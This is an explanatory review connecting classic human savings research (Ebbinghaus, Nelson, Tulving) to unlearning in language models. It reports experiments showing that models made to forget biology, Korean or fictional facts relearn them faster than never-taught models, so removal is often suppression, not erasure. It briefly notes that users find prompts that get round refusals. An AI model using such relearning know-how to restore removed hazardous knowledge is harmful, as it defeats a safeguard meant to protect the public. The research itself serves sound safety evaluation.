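# What classic savings research predicts about unlearning in large language models

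## Savings, unlearning and the three predictions

In the psychology of memory, savings is how much less effort it takes to relearn something than to learn it the first time. In AI research, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material, such as a private person's address or instructions for a weapon. Psychologists have measured savings since the nineteenth century, while work on removing particular passages from language models, the systems behind chatbots, dates from about 2022. Both fields face the same difficulty, because a person or model that no longer gives an answer may have lost it or may still hold it in a form that the question does not retrieve. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, uses the psychologists' measure to find out which has happened when a language model stops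 answering. The older experiments also yield predictions about what an unlearned model should do when someone trains it a little further, and there are now enough experiments on language models to check them.

### How Ebbinghaus measured forgetting

Once the score on a memory test that counts correct answers reaches zero, the test cannot distinguish a faint trace from no trace. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus addressed this by relearning the material and timing himself. In *Memory* (1885), he describes memorising series of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight series to a test, until he could recite each series twice without error. He relearned them to the same standard after between twenty minutes and 31 days, and ran 163 of these double tests on himself. He reasoned that relearning strengthens "hidden but yet existent dispositions", so he could measure what was left by comparing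 the work relearning takes with the work needed when no such dispositions exist.

The formula is

savings = (first learning effort − relearning effort) / first learning effort

where effort can be seconds, repetitions or, for a neural network, training steps. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give a worked case. Someone needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and, a day later, 20 to relearn it. The savings are (25 − 20) / 25 = 0.2, or 20 percent. A value of 0 means that relearning took as long as learning did, and a value of 1 means that nothing needed relearning. (Ebbinghaus also took the time spent on the recitations, about 85 seconds, out of the denominator.)

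Ebbinghaus's own savings fell from 58 percent after twenty minutes to 44 percent after an hour and 34 percent after a day. Then the curve flattened, and after 31 days he still saved 21 percent. He inferred that the effect of a first learning would vanish completely only after an indefinitely long time. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, which took about 70 hours, and got a similar curve except at 31 days. Dros then saved only 4 percent in repetitions, or 9 percent in seconds, and took longer to relearn two of his ten lists than he had taken to learn them. Savings can therefore come close to zero, and they can be negative for a single item.

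How much does the size of the number mean? Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings measure retention directly, provided that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time. Suppose strength grows at a rate v and the learner needs L seconds to reach the standard, which therefore sits at a strength of vL. After a delay t, a fraction f(t) of that strength remains. Relearning for L′ seconds has to make up the shortfall:

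vL · f(t) + vL′ = vL

Dividing by vL and rearranging gives (L − L′) / L = f(t). The learning rate and the standard both cancel, so the savings equal the fraction retained. If learning is not linear, the proof no longer applies, and savings of 40 percent need not mean twice as much memory as savings of 20 percent. Neural networks seldom learn at a steady pace, so it makes little sense to compare a person's savings percentage with a model's, but it still makes sense to ask whether relearning is faster at all.

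Measuring savings requires a fair comparison, because people get better at memorising syllables with practice, which by itself shortens the second learning. Murre and Chessa list this practice effect among the reasons psychologists largely gave up the measure. Ebbinghaus dealt with it by practising for a long time beforehand. A never-learned control is a stronger remedy. It consists of comparison items, or a comparison model, with no exposure to the target knowledge. If old items are relearned faster than new items of the same kind are learned under the same training, practice cannot explain the difference.

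### Stored and retrievable

The more common tests of memory are recall and recognition. In a recall test, the person produces the item. In a recognition test, the examiner supplies the item, and the person only has to decide whether it was on the list or pick it out from among wrong ones. People often recognise items they could not recall, which suggests that a failure of recall is weak evidence that the memory is gone.

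For cleaner evidence, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read word lists to 929 high-school students, announcing a category before each word or group of words ("weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on numbered blank lines, and the other half wrote them on sheets listing the category names. For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126 percent. Both groups heard the same list in the same way, so the difference had to arise at the test. Guessing explains little of the difference. For one list on which the names added only 1.7 words, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses would contribute about 0.16 of a word.

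They described the missing words as available in memory but not accessible. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork later proposed that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well the person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. The Bjork Lab's *Research* page illustrates this with the address of a childhood home. A person who can't recall that address will still relearn it much more quickly than they would learn one they had never heard. On this account, a recall test measures retrieval strength, and savings reveal some of the storage strength that recall misses.

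### What a language model stores, and how to take it out

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function, often billions of them, and whatever the model knows without looking it up is in the weights. Training sets them by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a text:

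loss = − sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. At each training step, gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first run it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts, adjusting weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining.

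Training on a sentence about the founding of the World Health Organization slightly changes a great many weights, each of which also helps store other facts. This kind of storage, in which no fact has a single location, is called a distributed representation. It is the main reason nobody can simply find a fact and delete it.

People still want facts deleted. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tests its method on the three usual cases, which are personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. Privacy came first, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite the Korean chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. For hazardous knowledge, developers already train models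 to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusal. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that making sure the knowledge is absent from the weights would offer a stronger assurance.

The clean way to remove material from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that material. This is far too expensive for models with billions of weights, so engineers alter the finished model instead and try to match what retraining would have produced. The forget set contains the text to be removed, and the retain set contains text whose content the model should still be able to reproduce. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built on this division. Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them.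 The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors are fictional, no information about them was in the pretraining data, so a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone serves as a true never-learned control. None of the four baseline unlearning methods they tested came acceptably close to this control.

The simplest method is gradient ascent on the forget set. It computes the same loss as ordinary training but moves the weights the other way, raising the loss on the chosen text and making that text less probable. Jang and colleagues introduced it for language models and found that a few such updates protected target passages from extraction with little or no harm to the general abilities of their larger models, though forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage. Its weakness is that it has no natural stopping point, because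 the loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes the usual result of going too far, in which the model loses neighbouring abilities along with the target and often produces gibberish.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place. In the version that Deeb and Roger use, the quantity to minimise is

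− (loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The coefficient α sets how strongly the method favors preservation, and with α = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this family of methods as the most direct and widely used approach. Some other methods, such as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), disrupt the model's internal activations on the forget set instead of targeting its output.

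### Suppression and erasure

Both formulas depend only on the model's output. The address becomes improbable whether a change breaks up the stored association between a name and an address or leaves the association intact and blocks the last step from it to the answer, so the loss does not show which of these happened. Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when the model reproduces it no more readily than text it never saw in training. That is a sensible standard for privacy in ordinary use, but it does not show whether the association remains either.

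Suppression means that the knowledge no longer shows in the model's output but is still held in the weights. Erasure means that the weights no longer carry any information about the removed fact, so someone with a full copy of them and unlimited computing power could do no better than guess. Erasure is a much stronger condition, but a model can behave well on a test after either one.

Language models can fail to answer while retaining much of what they learned, even when nobody is trying to make them forget. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that wrote new facts into a model one after another and tracked the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each. Among facts trained by repeated statements, those the model could no longer give in answer to any test question had kept about 69 percent of the gain in log-probability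 from the original training. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. This pattern looks much like that of Tulving and Pearlstone's students when they weren't given the category names, although a raised probability for a statement is only indirect evidence of an intact memory.

### The predictions

If unlearning mostly suppresses, then the classic research on forgetting predicts the following.

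1. A model relearns forgotten material faster than comparable new material.
2. Retraining a model on part of the forgotten material restores the rest.
3. A change of context brings forgotten material back.

The prediction of faster relearning applies Ebbinghaus's result to networks. In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model further and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that such tests lack a reliable baseline. If an answer reappears after some training on the facts being tested, the training may have uncovered it or taught it again.

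That objection does not apply to recovery of unshown items, meaning improvement on forgotten items that were not part of the retraining, as long as the retraining facts give no clue to the others. Distributed representation gives a reason to expect such recovery, because if the same weights serve many facts, training that repairs those weights for some facts should partly repair them for others. Ebbinghaus could not have observed this recovery because he always relearned the list he was measuring.

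The prediction about context comes from experiments on conditioning. An animal that has stopped responding to a signal in one cage may start again when the experimenter moves it to another, an effect called renewal. For a language model, the context is the prompt, including its wording, format and language.

Each prediction holds only under certain conditions, and the human evidence contains exceptions to all three. Dros showed almost no savings after a month. Practising some members of a category can make others harder to recall, which is the opposite of recovery. In the Bjork Lab's example, retrieving "orange" as a fruit reduces access to "banana". Tulving and Pearlstone's category names made no significant difference for a list of 12 words in three categories. For language models, relevant conditions include how far the unlearning went, whether the model learned the facts in pretraining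 or in later fine-tuning, and how closely the retraining material resembles what the model lost.

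## People relearn word pairs they can neither recall nor recognise

Ebbinghaus timed whole lists, so his figures do not show what happened to any one syllable. Part of the 21 percent he saved after a month may have come from syllables he could still recall, or at least recognise. To find out whether relearning detects memories that recall and recognition tests miss, an experimenter has to find the items a person fails on both tests and measure relearning for those items alone.

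Early studies suggested that relearning would detect no memories that a recognition test had missed. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) cites studies from 1922 and 1957 in which recognition looked like the more sensitive measure. If it is, a person who fails a recognition test has no memory left to find. But the studies reported the two measures in different units, and there is no obvious way to compare a 50 percent saving in trials with six words recalled out of ten.

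### Nelson's re-pairing design

The psychologist Thomas Nelson avoided the problem of units in 1971. His subjects learned a list of number-noun pairs, and he did not tell them they would be tested later. When they returned weeks later, he showed them each number and gave them unlimited time to recall its noun. He then divided the pairs they had missed into two groups. He showed them one group again unchanged, and in the other he shuffled the numbers and nouns into new combinations. Savings in this design are the difference between how well people relearn the unchanged pairs and how well they learn the shuffled ones.

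Suppose a student has missed 44-book, 17-doctor, 96-chair and 95-camp. The experimenter might keep 17-doctor and 95-camp, and turn the other two into 96-book and 44-chair. The student may well remember that "doctor" was on the list without knowing which number went with it. That would make 17-doctor easier to learn than a pair with a new noun, and a comparison with new nouns would wrongly count this advantage as memory for the pair. Shuffling removes the advantage because "book" and 96 were on the list too. Practice at learning such pairs also helps with the kept and shuffled pairs equally. If 17-doctor is still easier to learn than 96-book, some trace of the association must have survived, because the only remaining difference is that 17 and "doctor" were originally paired.

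The size of the difference is harder to interpret. A leftover link between 96 and "chair" could interfere with learning 96-book, which would make the shuffled pairs unusually hard and account for part of the difference. The main conclusion would still hold, since a link has to exist in order to interfere. The student has also already forgotten the unchanged pairs once, which suggests they are harder than random number-noun pairs, and this probably makes the difference smaller.

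In 1978 Nelson applied the design to pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised, and he found savings for those too.

### A test biased against savings

Groninger and Groninger thought Nelson's 1978 procedure had favored this result. People store material differently depending on the kind of test they expect. In a 1973 experiment by Jacoby, for instance, people recalled words from cues better when earlier lists had led them to expect that test. Nelson used recall tests to train his subjects and to measure savings, but he used a recognition test to decide which pairs they had forgotten. His subjects had therefore prepared for the savings test but not for the recognition test, so the recognition test might have missed some memories.

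The remedy was to reverse the arrangement, so that students learned by recognition and were tested for savings by recall. Thirty-five psychology students each learned 20 pairs. After every pass through the list, a student saw each number with five nouns from the list and had eight seconds to choose the right one. A correct choice did not count if the student rated it "just guessing". Once a student correctly recognised a pair, that pair was dropped from the list, which minimised overlearning. The students then took a reasoning test, so that the session would look like part of an ordinary test battery and they would not expect questions about the pairs later.

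The students returned after two, three or four weeks. They first went through all the numbers twice at their own pace, trying to recall the nouns, because people sometimes recall on a second attempt what they missed on the first. They then matched all 20 numbers to all 20 nouns on a sheet. The study used matching because an ordinary multiple-choice question would have shown the correct noun beside its number with only a few wrong ones, which might have taught the pair again.

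The students failed to recall between 81 and 86 percent of the pairs, and they correctly matched only 12 to 16 percent of those. The length of the delay made no meaningful difference, so Groninger and Groninger pooled the three groups. They re-paired about half of the missed items, keeping recognised and unrecognised pairs separate so that a noun whose old partner the student still recognised would not interfere with learning a pair made from forgotten material. Each student then studied the new list once. The percentages correct afterwards were as follows:

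| Test after one study trial | Neither recalled nor recognised: unchanged | Neither recalled nor recognised: re-paired | Recognised, not recalled: unchanged | Recognised, not recalled: re-paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8 seconds per item | 38.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 | 27.3 |
| Recall, no time limit | 38.3 | 31.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |
| Recognition (matching) | 46.0 | 33.7 | 62.5 | 43.2 |

Among pairs that students had neither recalled nor recognised, one study trial led to one and a half times as many correct answers on unchanged pairs as on re-paired ones in timed recall. The comparison used about 250 pairs of each kind. The advantage was weakest in recall without a time limit, at 7 percentage points, and was only just significant there in the pooled analysis. Pooling treats answers from the same student as independent, so Groninger and Groninger also computed a score for each student, and the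 average advantage was significant on all three tests.

They concluded that savings are a more sensitive measure than recognition. That seems right for the recognition test they used, but matching 20 numbers to 20 nouns is harder than choosing between two or three nouns, and the students did it only once before relearning. With an easier test or a second attempt, the students would probably have recognised some of the pairs that counted as unrecognised, though it is less likely that they would have recognised enough to explain a 13-point difference.

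Findings also differ on which tests show the savings. The psychologist Colin MacLeod reports in *The Six R's of Remembering* (2013) that his 1988 experiments with words and pictures confirmed savings for unrecognised items when the test after relearning was recall, but not when it was recognition. The students in the 1980 experiment, however, showed savings of about 12 points in recognition. The difficulty of the matching sheet may explain the difference, since picking one noun out of 20 requires more searching of memory than most recognition tests do.

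### A weak trace or an old route

Groninger and Groninger offer two explanations for why one more look at a pair helps a person who could not even recognise it. The first is that a memory can still exist when it is too weak for any test to detect. A study trial adds some strength to every pair, and a pair that starts just below the threshold needs less added strength to reach it than one that starts from nothing. This account also predicts that savings will be larger for pairs the students had recognised, whose traces were presumably stronger. They were larger on all three tests (33 points against 13 in timed recall), although there were only 40 unchanged and 44 re-paired items of this kind.

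That explanation is mostly a description, as they admit, without an account of how a trace gets stronger. Their second explanation is based on the tricks people use to learn arbitrary pairs. A student learning 49-money might think of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, 49 alone does not bring the gold rush to mind, and in a recognition test the wrong nouns interfere and discourage a long search. When 49 and "money" appear together again with an instruction to learn them, the situation resembles the original one, and the student remembers the link. If relearning partly works by restoring the original circumstances, it might also help people recall items they are not shown again. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information* (2022), restudying some items did improve recall of the others.

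The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment cannot separate them, but they would mean different things for someone trying to remove a memory. Under the first, the association has faded but a remnant persists. Under the second, the association may be well preserved, and the person has lost only the ability to retrieve it.

### Which parts of a meaning survive

Nelson also used relearning to study what remains of a forgotten item, including in a 1979 paper with Fehling and Moore-Glascock. Schacter's *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory* (1983) cites that paper as evidence of savings when both recall and recognition fail. Researchers in this line of work replace a forgotten noun with a related one and test whether the person learns the new pair faster than a pair with an unrelated noun.

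*Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) summarises what Nelson and Fehling had found by then. If a person has forgotten the pair 56-car, the easiest word to learn with 56 is "car" itself. "Vehicle" and "Buick" also have an advantage over unrelated words. But repeated experiments found no reliable savings for synonyms such as "auto", for antonyms, or for words that people merely associate with the original. This is strange, because "auto" is surely closer to "car" than "Buick" is. MacLeod draws on philosophers who argue that synonyms refer to the same things under different aspects and so do not share one underlying concept. That might explain the lack of savings for "auto", but it doesn't explain the advantage for "vehicle".

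Translations behaved differently from synonyms. MacLeod taught 20 pairs, half with English nouns and half with French ones, to students who knew both languages, and 23 of the students returned after five weeks. He then gave them one study trial on a list in a single language. Among the pairs they had forgotten, they got 70 percent right with the original word, 59 percent with its translation ("horse" for "cheval"), and 34 to 41 percent with an unrelated word. Scores depended significantly on whether the meaning was kept, but not on whether the language was. Savings were smaller but still present for items whose original word the student failed to produce on a further test after relearning, so they did not depend entirely on recalling the old word.

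These experiments don't control for familiarity as fully as re-pairing would. The unrelated nouns were new to the list, while "horse" had already appeared there in French. Some of its advantage could come from having seen the concept before, regardless of the number paired with it.

### Relearning after 67 years

The longest interval comes from one man, the psychologist Richard Atkinson. For his dissertation in 1954, he trained 84 people on fixed sequences of adjectives. A device showed one word every two seconds, and the participant had to call out the next word before it appeared. Atkinson scored the answers as they came, so he had to know the sequences thoroughly.

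Sixty-seven years later Atkinson became the subject, as Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) report in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*. They gave him two lists of adjectives from his dissertation, one of 12 words and one of 14, on separate days. Without his knowledge, half of each list kept its old order and the other half was scrambled, which serves the same purpose as Nelson's re-pairing. Over 15 passes through each list he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, although he reported no awareness that any of the words came from his dissertation.

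Maxcey and colleagues suggest that he had met words such as "angry" and "timid" in so many places since 1954 that seeing them again would not feel special. He would rarely have met them in the order he learned, or in any other fixed order that could interfere with it. They did not test whether he could recognise the old order, though they suspect he could not have. They call the result "anecdotal but suggestive" and give no statistics, because a difference this size in one person could be chance. The result also does not show that memory is permanent, a claim they consider probably untestable. The case adds little evidence to the controlled experiments, but it makes it harder to assume that a few decades are enough to erase an association.

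### What a fair comparison has to match

Relearning can speed up for reasons other than a surviving association. Miendlarzewska, Ciucci and colleagues (2018), in *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations*, had 19 people learn the screen positions of pictures and paid them for remembering half. After six weeks, they placed about 21 percent of the pictures in each half correctly, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. In the first round of relearning, which was unpaid, they did better on forgotten pictures from the paid half. The difference was small and gone by the second round. It could mean that the paid half had left stronger traces that the recall test did not detect. But the researchers point out that seeing a picture previously paired with money might revive the anticipation of reward and improve learning, and their design cannot rule this out.

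Experiments on movement raise a more basic doubt about whether savings shows that the original learning lasted. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* (2023), people learned an adjustment to their movements faster the second time. The speed-up came from a part of the adjustment that fades quickly, while the lasting part developed no faster than it had the first time. Savings of this kind might mean only that the learner has become quicker at adapting. For word lists, re-pairing rules out this explanation, as it does ordinary practice.

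The same reasoning applies to any learner. A multiple-choice exam is a recognition test, so a language model that scores no better than chance may still hold some of the associations behind the answers. If it then relearns people's addresses quickly, that by itself is weak evidence that it had retained who lives where, since it may know only the names, the streets and the format. A fairer test would compare this with how quickly it learns the same addresses shuffled among the same people. Zhou applies this principle in a control that uses training histories with the same names and answers, differing only in whether the model ever saw them paired.

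## Language models relearn forgotten facts faster than new ones

Nelson had to compare different word pairs within a single memory, because the same person can't both have learned a pair and never have learned it. With a language model, an experimenter can teach a fact to one copy and withhold it from an otherwise identical copy, put both through the same forgetting, and then measure how quickly each learns the fact. Zhou ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights.

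Zhou used 576 facts about invented things, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact uses one of six relations, such as "element", and each relation has eight possible answers. The model cannot have learned these facts in pretraining, and Zhou also discarded the 12.6 percent of candidates for which the model happened to rank the intended answer first. The main results come from 192 facts that were not used to tune the procedure.

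### One fact with three histories

For the Myrorak fact, the three histories look like this:

- Learned: the model trains on statements that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- Control: the model trains on statements about Myrorak's registry code and on statements that zoridium is the element of something else, called Dalooq. Myrorak and zoridium never appear together.
- Wrong answer: the model trains on statements that Myrorak's element is queltrium, another of the eight possible elements.

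Zhou rotates the facts among three copies, each with a mixture of the three histories, so that every fact has every history once. An unusually easy fact therefore helps all the histories equally. All copies train for the same number of steps, stopping once every copy gives at least 90 percent of the answers it was taught.

To cause forgetting, Zhou then trains every copy on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. The learned facts' lead over control facts shrinks quickly, reaches its lowest point after roughly 75 to 125 steps, and then partly recovers even though the old facts never reappear. Relearning starts from step 100. Each fact gets its own short fine-tuning run on two statements that give the correct answer, and the test prompts are worded differently from the training statements.

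### The measure and the result

The score depends only on how the model divides its probability among the eight valid answers:

p = probability of the correct answer / total probability of the eight valid answers

L = log(p / (1 − p))

L is the log-odds. A model that guesses evenly among the eight answers has p = 1/8 and L = −1.95, and at p = 0.9, L is 2.20. Learning only to reply with an element's name does not increase L, because all eight answers are element names.

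The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0). Zhou averages this gain over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and defines savings as the average in the learned history minus the average in the control history. If a fact's average gain is 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in the learned history and 1.8 nats in the control history, its savings are 0.2 nats. Savings defined this way measure extra learning from the same effort, unlike Ebbinghaus's percentage.

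Relearning raised the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.177 nats more for previously learned facts than for control facts, which means it multiplied the odds by about 19 percent more. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave differences of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats, and the confidence interval excluded zero each time. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, when the model knew nearly all the facts in both groups.

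A second experiment included the wrong-answer history. Learned facts again did better than control facts, by 0.170 nats, although the interval excluded zero in only two of the three repetitions. Wrong-answer facts differed from control facts by −0.002 nats. Practising a wrong answer to the question about Myrorak's element therefore gave the model no detectable head start on the correct one. The intervals are wide enough to allow a small effect in either direction.

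Zhou also measured the savings in updates. Facts from a separate pool that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach p = 0.9. Learned facts reached it about 0.69 updates sooner than control facts, a saving of about 18 percent of the updates needed to teach a new fact. This percentage is less certain than the log-odds result because the difference is less than one update, the estimate depends on interpolating between widely spaced tests, and its interval included zero in one repetition.

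### How the design compares with re-paired word lists

Nelson shuffled the pairs at relearning, whereas Zhou shuffles the original training and then has all copies of the model relearn the same statement. Both sides of the comparison therefore use the same fact, so neither can have harder items, as one side could with the word lists.

The design also gives an idea of how much old associations interfere with new ones. A re-paired word is most like a fact with the wrong-answer history, since both have an old association that competes with the new one. Learned facts did 0.171 nats better than wrong-answer facts. After adjusting for starting levels, wrong-answer facts did only 0.03 to 0.05 nats worse than control facts, so interference seems to explain a minor part of that advantage in this model, though it could matter more in people.

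The word-list experiments are stronger in one respect, because their students had failed to recall or recognise the pairs in question, while the language model had only partly forgotten its facts.

### The problem of partial forgetting

When relearning began, learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of control facts, a lead more than twice the size of the savings. If facts that start higher also improve faster, the savings could be a by-product of knowledge that was still measurable before relearning.

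To make the model forget more, Zhou overwrote the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate. This reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, but it also raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, to about 1,900. The gap shrank only because the model had stopped working, so savings measured there would not have been meaningful.

Zhou instead adjusted the savings statistically, by fitting a line relating each fact's savings to its remaining advantage and reading off the savings at an advantage of zero. The adjusted savings were positive in all three repetitions and larger than the unadjusted figure in two. A second method, which compared learned and control facts with similar starting levels, gave savings of 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, again more than without the adjustment. Both methods need enough facts whose starting levels overlap, and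 Zhou claims only that the savings remain after adjusting for the behavior measured before relearning.

The results at other points in the stream also count against the by-product explanation. After 250 steps, the remaining gap had grown back to between 1.1 and 1.5 nats, about three times its size at step 100, yet the savings were the same 0.177 nats. Savings stayed between roughly 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, though with only three repetitions, a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. At the start of the stream, savings were −4.89 nats because the model still knew the learned facts so well that they had almost no room to improve.

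The original plan was to avoid the problem by waiting until the learned and control copies behaved equivalently. Zhou set a limit of 0.03 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, but the distance never fell below about 0.042. The limit was too strict, since even two models with the same history that differed only in their random seed were 0.040 apart. The same mistake is easy to make when testing whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the forget set. The limit should be at least the ordinary distance between two retrained models, although that distance doesn't determine how much additional difference is harmless.

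These results come from one small model and from invented facts it had learned shortly before. The model forgot them because it was learning other things, which may damage a memory differently from a method designed to remove it.

### Speech models that lose a first language

Forgetting was much more complete in an experiment on speech recognition. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used speech models to imitate children adopted abroad, who typically lose their first language completely. Yet Korean-born adults raised in Sweden and the Netherlands have relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. A critical period in the developing brain might explain this, but speech models have no such period, so faster relearning in a model would need another cause.

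Each model had 109 million weights and trained on one language (German, French or English) for 8,400 updates before switching abruptly to another. To track the loss of German in a model that had switched to French, Plantinga and colleagues connected its encoder, which processes the sound, to the original German decoder, which turns the processed sound into text. After 4,000 updates in French, this combination predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.4 percent when the sound was shuffled, so the decoder was getting almost nothing useful from the encoder. The encoder could have lost the German information or started to represent it in a form that the old decoder cannot use.

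Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German again and counted the updates needed to reach 70 percent accuracy. Models that had started with German needed 14.3 percent fewer updates than models that had trained only on French, and 12.8 percent fewer than models that had started with English before switching to French. The English-first models had also switched languages, and English is closely related to German, so most of the advantage must come from the early exposure to German itself.

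To find out where in the network the advantage came from, the researchers swapped groups of encoder layers between models that had started with German and models that had trained only on French. After briefly readjusting on French, both sets of models trained on German as before. Swapping the first four layers reduced the advantage most. These layers process features of sound below the level of phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another. In a separate test, models that had once trained on German let a simple classifier identify German phonemes more accurately from these early layers, but not from the last layers.

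The surviving knowledge was therefore mostly low-level features useful for hearing German, rather than German words. The percentage is close to Zhou's 18 percent, but it measures something else. Zhou's control facts differ from the learned facts only in the link between name and answer, whereas even the English-first models lacked every feature particular to German. So a model that relearns a whole subject quickly may have kept the general building blocks and lost the specific facts.

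### Relearning after deliberate unlearning

The savings are much larger when researchers set out to remove a subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then applied RMU, the method that disrupts internal activations, to make it forget biology. Further training on biology text brought its loss on that subject back to the baseline level after 13 million tokens. A comparison model that had never trained on articles classified as biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed 92 million tokens to reach the same level. Ebbinghaus's formula gives

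savings = (92 − 13) / 92 = 0.86

or 86 percent. Another comparison model had missed only the biology articles and needed 85 million tokens, which still gives savings of 85 percent. Whether the comparison model knew the neighbouring subjects therefore makes little difference.

Part of the gap between 86 and 18 percent comes from differences between the controls. A model trained without any biology articles has to learn technical vocabulary, organism names and the usual way of writing about them, along with the facts. Zhou's control copies had already learned the names, the answers and the format. The rest of the gap is probably because RMU did little damage to what the model had learned, but this experiment cannot show how much of the advantage comes from individual facts.

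TOFU, the test with fictional authors, gives a closer comparison because its never-taught model has learned to answer the same kinds of questions about other authors. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) gave several unlearned models and the never-taught model the same additional training on the forget and retain sets together. They measured extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. One of the unlearning methods, negative preference optimization (NPO), modifies gradient ascent so that the loss cannot grow without limit.

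| Model | 3B: before | 3B: after | 3B: gain | 1B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the forget set | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.198 | 0.205 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.553 | 0.358 | 0.318 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.497 | 0.376 | 0.315 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.700 | 0.637 |

The larger RMU model started slightly below the never-taught model and finished far above it. Visible leftover knowledge is unlikely to explain this, although extraction strength could miss a faint preference for the right answer. The additional training was so short that the never-taught model learned almost nothing from it. Dividing the smaller RMU model's gain by that of the smaller never-taught model would make RMU look about 90 times faster, but this ratio reflects the length of the training more than memory. When Chen and colleagues retrained the larger RMU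 model on the forget set alone, it gained only 0.085, against 0.022 for the never-taught model, so the size of the advantage depends on how the models are retrained.

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, comes closest to the behavioral match that Zhou could not reach. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly, so that it responded to Korean as if it had never encountered the language. Yet when both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle.

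A third model began with random weights and learned to imitate the oracle in the same way. It later learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Imitating the oracle therefore does not speed up the learning of Korean, and the bilingual model must have learned faster because of what its weights still contained. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division. Models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible also relearned quickly. The paper reports its results as learning curves at several learning rates, so it gives no single percentage to compare with the 18 or the 86.

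An unlearned model can also start relearning at a disadvantage to a model that was never taught the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model retrained without the forget set still gives some of the missing answers a fairly high probability, presumably because the remaining data make them easy to guess. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all the missing answers. A model unlearned this way may therefore have to catch up with the never-taught model before it can overtake it, so comparing their relearning times can understate what the unlearned model has kept.

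### When the advantage runs out

Savings can eventually disappear if forgetting continues for long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar with rules at four levels, from neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. The researchers then continued training the networks on sequences that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped using the dropped rules in the sequences they produced, but they could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

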